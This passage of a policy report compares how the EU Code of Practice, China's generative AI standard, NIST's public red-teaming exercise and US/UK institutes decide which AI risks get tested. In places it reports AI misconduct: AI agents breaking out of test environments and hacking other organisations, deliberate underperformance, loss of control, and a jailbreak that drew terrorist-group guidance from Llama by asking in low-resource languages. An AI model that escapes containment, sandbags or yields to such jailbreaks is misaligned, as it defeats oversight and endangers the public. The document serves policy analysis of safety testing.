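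The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone, it can rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

How often companies can use this exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports positive feedback and some concerns, and the AI Office may still change its views. High standards would make outside evaluations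 more credible, but they would also shrink the pool of evaluators, at least at first, making it easier for a company to report that it had found no qualified evaluator.

### How much access is enough?

Under the Code, evaluators must get "adequate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but it is vague about the rest. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

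*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a research paper from January 2026, proposes three levels of access to match these three meanings. The levels have no official status.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What else they learn | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Question it, read its written reasoning, and use versions without refusals or filters | Its standing instructions, the outline of its training data, and its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
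| 2: state of the art | Also retrain it on their own data and see how probable it considers each possible next word | Also the developer's testing methods and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3: more innovative | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

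Testers with better access can retrain a model to bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions miss, and they may be able to tell from its internal workings whether it is deliberately underperforming. But this access could leak trade secrets, and the developer's staff must spend time on security and support. The paper suggests that developers could limit these problems by, for instance, keeping the model on their own servers or appointing someone to deal with the testers.

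Practice fell well short of this when the paper appeared. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside evaluator had tried the highest level on a model whose developer keeps it private. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) told the Commission that outsiders could usually only send a model questions and read its answers.

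The paper presents the first level as the minimum for complying with the Code, though it adds that best practice might not always be enough. That minimum looks too low for a major new model, because the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and its signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to meet that standard. On this reading, a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor would need the second level, which the researchers consider "clearly within reach". They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could see only public information about the access companies give.

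### From a list of risks to an evaluator's brief

Suppose a company is about to release Heron, a model that can work alone on office tasks for days and also chats with lonely people in a friendly voice. An older model, Egret, has already been through the process.

| Step | What the company must do | What it chooses for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate risks | List risks that the model could pose, using the five broad types | Adds emotional dependence and biased hiring, but doesn't think of scams against elderly people |
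| Selection | Keep those that are systemic, and all four mandatory risks | Keeps emotional dependence and drops biased hiring, because weaker models show that too |
| Scenarios | Describe how each harm could happen, in appropriate number and detail | Writes one hacking scenario, in which a criminal gang attacks a hospital |
| Thresholds | Say what level of risk would be unacceptable, with a safety margin | For hacking, sets the limit at breaking into a well-defended network without human help |
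| Exemption | Compare the model with a safe reference model, if it wants to use this exemption | Decides that Heron is no riskier than Egret for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so no outsiders test for these |
| Evaluators | Appoint qualified, independent outsiders for the remaining risks | Picks one firm for hacking and loss of control and another for manipulation, but finds nobody for emotional dependence |
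| Access | Provide adequate access, information, time and other resources | Offers a version without refusals for 20 business days, but doesn't allow retraining |

The hacking evaluator's brief might now read: "You have 20 business days to find out whether Heron, with its refusals off and the tools a criminal gang would have, can break into a well-defended hospital network by itself."

This is a good brief because it names an attacker, a target and a measure of success. The Code requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, so the evaluator would also have grounds to ask for better tools. But the company made all seven choices before she started, so however well she works, she won't discover the scams against elderly people, and she will learn little about what an amateur could do to a small firm with weak defences.

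Eighth, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time it releases Heron, it normally has to send the AI Office a report justifying its decision, with the test results, any available reports from the outside evaluators, and its reasons for choosing those evaluators or for using an exemption. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The AI Office can question any of the choices, but people may already be using the model by then.

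### What happens after release

The Code also requires signatories to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. They might collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, study how customers use the model, or look for signs of misuse in malware and on public forums. They must report how the model is used, and they must update their assessment if an incident or a new use undermines it.

Outsiders have stronger rights at this stage. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the responsible-testing rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's usual terms, by contrast, let it approve what its outside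 assessors publish. Independent evaluators may also be freer to choose their own questions than those a company hires before release. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

If the company finds or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a serious incident, it must report to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

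The reporting duty therefore covers much more than the four risks that every signatory must assess. The makers of Heron would have to report serious discrimination in hiring even though they had decided not to test for it, and take the incident into account in later assessments. This is a sensible way to correct an incomplete list, but it works only after someone has been harmed, and only if the company connects the harm to its model.

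### Should more risks be mandatory?

The third draft made it optional to assess most risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a code of practice should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on.

There is a reasonable case for the short list. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a company can discriminate against job applicants without an advanced model. Other EU laws already deal with discrimination and privacy. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a long mandatory list could spread them too thinly to test anything properly.

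But the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Advanced capabilities can also make an existing problem much bigger, because companies will hand more decisions to a more capable model.

Four risks seem about right as a minimum. The bigger weakness is that the developer selects all the others, largely out of public view. It must describe its selection process to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may never learn that Heron's makers considered biased hiring and dropped it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, since developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when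 to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Companies could start by publishing the risks they rejected, with reasons, which would take little effort and give outsiders something specific to dispute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, requesting corrective measures and fining a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The power to evaluate models matters most for the scope of testing, because it lets a regulator decide what to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules for these evaluations, which came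 into force on August 10 and cover how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests deal with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

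OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted particular attention because their AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

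The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the exemption covered all internal testing, the Commission would have much less power over how developers manage risks before release.

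The AI Office is also considering whether outside evaluators should work within companies. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all leading developers to host several independent organisations and let them assess incidents of real-world harm as well as the models. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depended on their findings. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invites proposals for a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include how evaluators could widen an assessment's scope after it has begun, and how to resolve the dispute if the company objects.

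## China's generative AI standard, with a quota of questions for each risk

China's standard for generative AI lists 31 risks and sets a minimum number of test questions for each. The EU's Code names four risks that developers must assess, but lets them decide how many questions or attempts to use for each.

The standard grew out of rules that China issued in July 2023. If a company offers the public a chatbot or image generator that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities. The rules were vague about what an assessment should involve. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail in February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on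 November 1, 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)). The national standard is recommended rather than legally binding, but companies use it to prepare the documents they must file.

### The risks and the quotas

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. The last covers badly wrong or useless answers from services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

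| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including their health and privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Failures in services with higher safety requirements | 2 | 20 |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 1,130, so the provider can choose which risks the other 870 cover. The bank must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

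The assessor runs two checks, each on the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. People do one check, and the other uses software such as keyword searches. In both, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't meet it by adding a filter that catches bad answers.

Two smaller question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One contains questions it should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, so that a provider can't pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

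| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

These figures are the same in both documents, but their status differs. In 2024, the list of risks was a formal part of the requirements, while TC260 used the word "should" for the quotas, which meant a provider could miss them without affecting its overall result. In 2025, the list and the quotas both moved to appendices marked "for reference". The list still matters because the 90% rule, which is in the main text, relies on it to define an acceptable answer. The quotas look more like advice on how to run the test.

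### What the quotas measure

A provider that follows the quotas gets 100% breadth, because every risk on the list has some questions. This is an advantage over exercises in which testers can concentrate on whatever is easiest to attack. The quotas also set a public minimum depth, which OpenAI and the EU don't do.

But the number of questions is only one part of depth. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk newsletter contributor Bit Wise, points out that the tests use simple questions and answers and don't require red-teaming. The same is true of the final version. The test is in effect a benchmark, although the provider rewrites some of it every month.

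Four of the 31 risks are also catch-all categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content". They make the list look complete, but a provider can satisfy this one with 50 questions about a single kind of discrimination that the list doesn't name, so readers learn little about what the provider tested from a claim that it covered the category.

### How to pass while failing a risk

Suppose a provider's bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum 50 about promoting terrorism or extremism. The assessor draws 1,000 questions from the bank at random.

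average number in the sample = 1,000 × 50 ÷ 2,000 = 25

The actual number will vary but will usually be between 18 and 32. The service can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass, so it could fail all 25 questions on terrorism, get everything else right, and score 97.5%.

A risk with only 20 questions would have ten in the sample on average. A service could therefore fail every question in the group of risks to other people's rights, which include endangering someone's physical or mental health, and still score about 93%.

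Neither document sets a separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can do badly on one risk and still pass overall. The refusal test comes closest to preventing this, but it covers only 17 of the risks and has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions are about terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain 12 of them on average. A model could wrongly answer all 12 and still pass by refusing the other 288, which are 96% of the sample.

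Expanding the question bank can make a sample less likely to cover every risk. According to Bit Wise, provincial regulators often expect more than the minimum, and NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions. If a provider expands its bank to 10,000 questions but leaves only 20 on privacy, a sample of 1,000 will contain two of them on average, and about 12% of the time it will contain none.

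The samples are too small to require 90% on every risk. With 25 questions on each of the first 17 risks and ten on each of the rest, a service that gives acceptable answers 95% of the time on each risk would still fall below 90% on at least one risk about 97% of the time by chance. A pass mark for each risk would need much larger quotas. Reporting the score for each risk next to the total would be easier, and would make a very bad score stand out.

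### Who writes the questions, and who asks them

About 40 organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. As in the EU, the companies had a say in the list but did not control it.

The provider writes the questions, however. Under TC260-003 it can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it runs the assessment itself, the people responsible, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. Industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that practically nobody had hired a third party. A provider that writes the questions and marks the answers can make the test easy and still meet every quota.

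The authorities therefore do tests of their own. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the procedure:

1. The provider does its own assessment and sends the results to the provincial internet regulator, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords.
2. It also supplies test accounts, some with added content moderation and some without, so officials can examine both the model and the safeguards.
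3. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and runs a technical safety test.
4. If the service passes, the national regulator reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review before it issues a filing number.

A company that builds its product on a model another provider has already filed goes through a simpler registration and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. This avoids repeated work, but the product may have users and risks that the original provider never considered. A counselling app for teenagers needs different test questions from a general chatbot, even if both run on the same model.

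The regulators don't publish their own questions. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and found no official account of what the authorities test, though everyone interviewed expected the content of answers to be the main concern. A July 2024 Financial Times report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described officials asking models batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said it failed the first time and "the reason wasn't very clear". The company had to ask its peers and guess what to change, and the process took months.

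It makes sense to keep the questions secret, since providers could otherwise prepare for them. But the regulators could publish their categories, sample sizes and pass marks without revealing the questions. Outsiders can work out the minimum coverage of the provider's test, but not of the regulators' test, which decides whether the service can launch. They also can't tell how many services fail it at least once. The authorities had announced 190 successful filings by August 2024, but they don't publish unsuccessful ones, and a company that fails can adjust its model and try again.

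MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, made different choices for AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. It chose 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The first version had 24,000 prompts, an average of 2,000 per category, and MLCommons kept half of them secret for official tests. Developers don't write the questions for their own official test, and each system gets an overall grade and one for every hazard, so a very bad result on one hazard is hard to hide. But the test is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad grade can choose not to take it.

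### The most severe risks

The 31 risks mostly concern what a model writes. They don't include the ability to hack a network or a tendency to evade human control, and none specifically covers biological or chemical weapons. A provider could include questions about nerve gas under terrorism, but the quotas don't require it to.

TC260-003 did mention such dangers in its general provisions. It told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions or pass marks for these risks. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

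Chinese authorities have since covered these risks in a separate series of documents. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training and also discussed humans losing control of advanced systems.

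TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14. Its preface describes a jump in the automation and scale of cyberattacks, and raises the question of whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It has appendices on grading risks by severity and on managing the risks of AI agents. In July, TC260 also published drafts of narrower guidance on the security of AI browsers and of interactions between agents (USITO (2026)).

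The framework isn't binding. In an interview published by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies. Regulators might use it to widen their own tests, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell because regulators don't publish the scope of those tests.

Adding these dangers to the question bank would not be enough. A 90% pass mark makes some sense for offensive remarks, where one more bad answer does limited harm, but not for instructions on building a weapon, where a single useful answer could be all an attacker needs. Testing an agent also requires giving it tools and watching what it does, which no quota of questions can replace.

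Some of this testing already happens outside the standard. Concordia AI runs its own programme for monitoring the risks of advanced models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

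## The NIST public exercise, where outsiders worked from a government taxonomy

In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an exercise in which members of the public attacked AI systems. NIST supplied the list of risks, and a nonprofit called Humane Intelligence recruited the participants. An online round was followed by a smaller one at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was much more open than testing in China, where providers usually write their own test questions and mark the answers themselves.

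### The precedent at DEF CON

Humane Intelligence had helped run a much bigger event the year before with the nonprofit SeedAI and the hacker community AI Village. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people spent two and a half days attacking language models from eight developers. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, they exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, and 220 of the participants were community college students.

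The organisers set 21 challenges, on subjects such as bias, misinformation and cybersecurity. KQED reported that players earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. The organisers had decided what counted as a harm and how many points each was worth, so players who wanted to win had little reason to look for other harms. According to their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the organisers accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions. That is 42%, though the slides give 45.39%.

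The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) describes the event as a prototype for later ones. Officials hoped the data would show how well the companies' safeguards had worked.

### The online round

The 2024 exercise used the taxonomy in NIST's Generative AI Profile, published that July. The Profile lists 12 risks and supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Some of the risks concern what a model might write, such as instructions for a weapon, while others, such as environmental damage, have little to do with any single conversation.

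Any US resident over 18 could enter the online round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues presented in October 2025, reports that 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security specialists.

The round was part of a pilot for ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme for measuring what AI systems do in realistic settings. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Kennedy and colleagues say that the public attacked three language models.

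NIST's team wrote three scenarios based on the profile. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that each one stands in for a broader risk.

| Scenario | What the application must avoid | Risk it represents |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Revealing plot twists | Access to private data, intellectual property or dangerous material |
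| Meal Planner | Ignoring a user's diet or allergies | Working worse for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Stating false travel information confidently | Confabulation, or making things up |

An application could also fail by withholding information that it was allowed to give, so a developer couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

Using plot twists as stand-ins for dangerous information let NIST run the test with hundreds of strangers without handling real secrets. The method relies on people coaxing out a plot twist in much the same way as they would coax out something dangerous. It is doubtful how far this holds, because developers train their models hard to refuse questions about weapons, whereas the rule against spoilers was new for this test. An application could keep every plot twist secret and still help someone make a nerve agent, or the reverse.

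### From a conversation to a category

Schwartz and colleagues describe, among other failures, a travel application that confidently gives the flight time from Los Angeles to Sydney as three hours, when it is about 15. Suppose a tester gets this answer by asking for help with a long weekend in Australia.

NIST's system saves the exchange with its scenario and the type of test. A trained annotator then compares it with the rules for Pathfinder, which forbid confident falsehoods. She records that a risk is present and that the application broke its guardrail. If the application had said "about three hours, but check with the airline", she would have to decide whether that was confident enough to count as a violation.

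The finding counts as confabulation because NIST assigned that risk to the scenario before testing began. This works well for the flight to Sydney, but less well for some failures in the meal scenario. If the application suggests a peanut sauce to someone with a nut allergy, the scenario treats this as evidence of unequal performance between groups of users. But one bad recipe can't show inequality without a comparison to the recipes other people get. The obvious danger is that the user could end up in hospital, and none of the 12 risks is specifically about physical harm from bad advice.

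The tester also fills in a questionnaire about how many attacks she tried, how many worked, how much effort they took and whether she saw harmful outcomes outside the scenario. The last question is a good way to find out what the list has missed, but the answers don't affect any of the example scores that NIST published.

### What the scores measured

Seven annotators worked through 508 conversations from the pilot, including some that didn't involve red-teaming. NIST (2025) reports 964 judgements in the category that covers broken guardrails. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer meant they didn't have to decide. A smaller set of judgements, which NIST calls calibrated, had 49 yeses and 218 noes. Of the definite answers, 29% were yes in the first set and 18% in the second. The number of yeses isn't the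 number of separate flaws, since several annotators could judge the same conversation.

NIST then combined annotators' and testers' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. For one travel application, the annotators' answers about the red-teaming gave 3.52 and the testers' own answers gave 2.24:

red-teaming score = (3.52 + 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88

The pilot also included prewritten questions and "field testing", in which people used the applications for ordinary purposes.

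| Type of test | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten questions | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the overall score is the highest of the three above it. Red-teaming produced the worst score for only one of the three applications. The TV application did worst in ordinary use, and the meal application did worst on prewritten questions, which included requests for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease.

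This was a small pilot, and the score measures whether an application met the requirements of its intended use, so both unhelpful and dangerous answers can raise it. Still, the results are a reason to include ordinary users. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a practitioner in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*: "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." NIST avoided this problem by giving these users an everyday task and asking them about the result.

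### The Arlington round

The organisers chose the team for the in-person round from the 30 highest scorers online. The round took place on October 24–26, 2024, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. One of those invited wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that developers now had to worry about "a humanities Ph.D. having the skills to break their model".

Kennedy and colleagues describe the co-organiser only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". It was almost certainly NIST, because Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had announced both rounds as a joint project of NIST and Humane Intelligence.

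Companies applied to have their systems tested, and the organisers chose four. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists them as Llama, a language model from Meta; Anote, an AI platform; a tool from Synthesia that makes video avatars; and a security product built by Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco. The companies sent staff to the exercise.

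The testers split into two teams and tried to make the systems produce the behaviour described in six risk categories from NIST's profile. They also had to assess how useful the profile was for red-teaming, in each category and for each system, which is an unusual task for testers. OpenAI, by comparison, lets its invited experts narrow or widen the areas they test.

According to The Decoder, the testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. The 139 are methods of attack, so several could lead to the same harm. Without the number of attempts, or a breakdown by category and system, the total is weak evidence of how safe any of the four systems was, and it can't show how thoroughly the teams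 covered the six categories.

### The missing report

The testers wrote up their results, but the government never published the report. One of the testers confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and hints at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office.

The reason is less certain. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by *Wired*, people familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government's interest had shifted to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said it had been very difficult to publish such studies even under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

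The evidence for political pressure therefore comes from anonymous sources, though they had reason to expect such pressure. In July 2025, the administration's AI action plan called for more red-teaming of this kind, but also for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. These subjects overlap with the profile's risks of poor information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. Testers can use a government's list instead of one that a company may have chosen to suit itself, but the government's list can change after an election.

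NIST published its report on the online round in November 2025, which describes in detail how an application handled television spoilers. The public must rely on press accounts to learn what happened when testers attacked commercial products.

### Which categories could testers use?

The Decoder reports that some of the profile's categories were too vague to be useful in practice, but doesn't say which. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the six categories used in Arlington. The reported findings show which risks some of the testers' work falls under. Some of the 12 risks are easier to test through conversation than others.

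| Risk in NIST's profile | Where it came up in 2024 | Can testers find it through conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Online, through spoilers | Yes, if experts judge the answers |
| Confabulation | Online, in travel plans | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Arlington, in advice on joining terrorist groups | Yes |
| Data privacy | Both rounds | Yes |
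| Environmental impacts | No reported finding | No, they need data on energy and water |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Online, through meal plans | Partly, by comparing many answers |
| Human-AI configuration, such as unhealthy attachment | Among the aims in Arlington | Partly, because attachment takes time |
| Information integrity, such as disinformation | Among the aims in Arlington | Partly, because harm depends on how far it spreads |
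| Information security | Arlington, in guidance for cyberattacks | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Online, through spoilers | Partly, because someone must check who owns the material |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | No reported finding | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | No reported finding | No, they need records of suppliers and data |

Llama's answers about terrorist groups fit the category of dangerous content, but that category does not explain why the attack worked. The attack depended on the choice of language, which suggests that Llama's safeguards were weaker in some languages than in others. A developer that looked only at the category might block Gujarati questions about terrorism and leave Gujarati speakers less protected against other harms. The finding needs at least two labels, one for the harm and one for the weakness that allowed it.

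*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) is more positive about the profile. It argues that the profile makes NIST's abstract framework concrete, and that red teams can turn the profile's suggested actions into objectives and pass marks. The online round shows that this is possible but takes a lot of work. To test for confabulation, NIST had to invent a travel application, write rules about what it could output and train people to judge the answers. Another team starting from the word "confabulation" could have designed a very different test.

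### Who gets to define harm?

Kennedy and colleagues want red-teaming to reveal a system's whole "harm surface", a goal closer to completeness than to coverage. Testers can never be sure they have reached it, but aiming for it gives them a reason to question the list they work from.

Kennedy and colleagues make two criticisms of the usual practice. The first is that a developer's own red team has too narrow a view. Its members may know too much about the system or be too similar to one another, and they favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might come up with. For example, a company might file a conversation under "harassment" when the user's complaint is that the chatbot kept bringing up her divorce.

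Their second criticism is that popular lists of risks are too general to turn into tests, because norms, values and ways of speaking differ from place to place. A tester given the category "hateful content" still has to work out which words are insulting in Telugu, and to whom. A third exercise, which Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024, dealt with this more directly. Testers looked for bias in nine countries and languages, and the exercise produced data for building new benchmarks.

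The NIST exercise only partly answers the first criticism. It brought in a wider range of testers but replaced the developers' categories with the government's. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the ARIA team chose impacts that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning. That makes the method easier to reuse but the categories more general, which was the second criticism. Later versions are supposed to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. Users would presumably need an agency or company to do this for them. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations.

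### Testing finished systems

Singh and colleagues studied three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. They object that such events let the public evaluate systems that companies have already built but give it no say in systems still under development. Some of them have first-hand experience of the problem, since their nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, helped host the DEF CON event. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI red-teaming in general.

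When the public tests a finished product, the company has already decided what the product is for and whom it should serve. A tester can show that a companion chatbot encourages dependence, but by then it is late to ask whether the company should sell one to teenagers. The company also benefits from the testers' work and can usually decide what to do about their findings.

Organisers of public events reply that more people should help define safety. One organiser, whom Singh and colleagues call Emily, said safety must be "defined continuously by a broad range of people", and that a public competition was a sensible way to do this. Austin Carson of SeedAI, who helped organise the DEF CON event, told KQED that people from different backgrounds speak and think differently. Kennedy and colleagues add that public exercises can help small companies that couldn't afford such testing themselves,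 and that a public partner helps civil society keep its influence over the agenda.

These are good reasons to hold public events, but Emily's argument supports more than a competition with fixed challenges. If a broad range of people should define safety, some of them should help write the categories. The Arlington testers came closest to this when they assessed NIST's profile, but the public never got to read their assessment.

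AI Village tried another approach at DEF CON in 2024. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner explains that the organisers asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, a document describing what a model is supposed to do. The participants still had to work with a finished model, but developers could use the same idea before building a product, by showing its intended users a draft list of risks and asking what is missing.

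## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

NIST also has a unit that tests AI models before their developers release them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Both depend on developers to hand over their models voluntarily.

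### Who chooses the subjects

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access and research, and exchange staff, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the British institute's index of its publications. Late that year they reported on joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The US government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing of models with reduced safeguards and testing in classified settings.

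CAISI also leads a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's membership suggests an interest in hacking and in nuclear and biological weapons, but doesn't establish what it plans to test.

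In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these areas clearly covers the risk of a chatbot making lonely people dependent on it.

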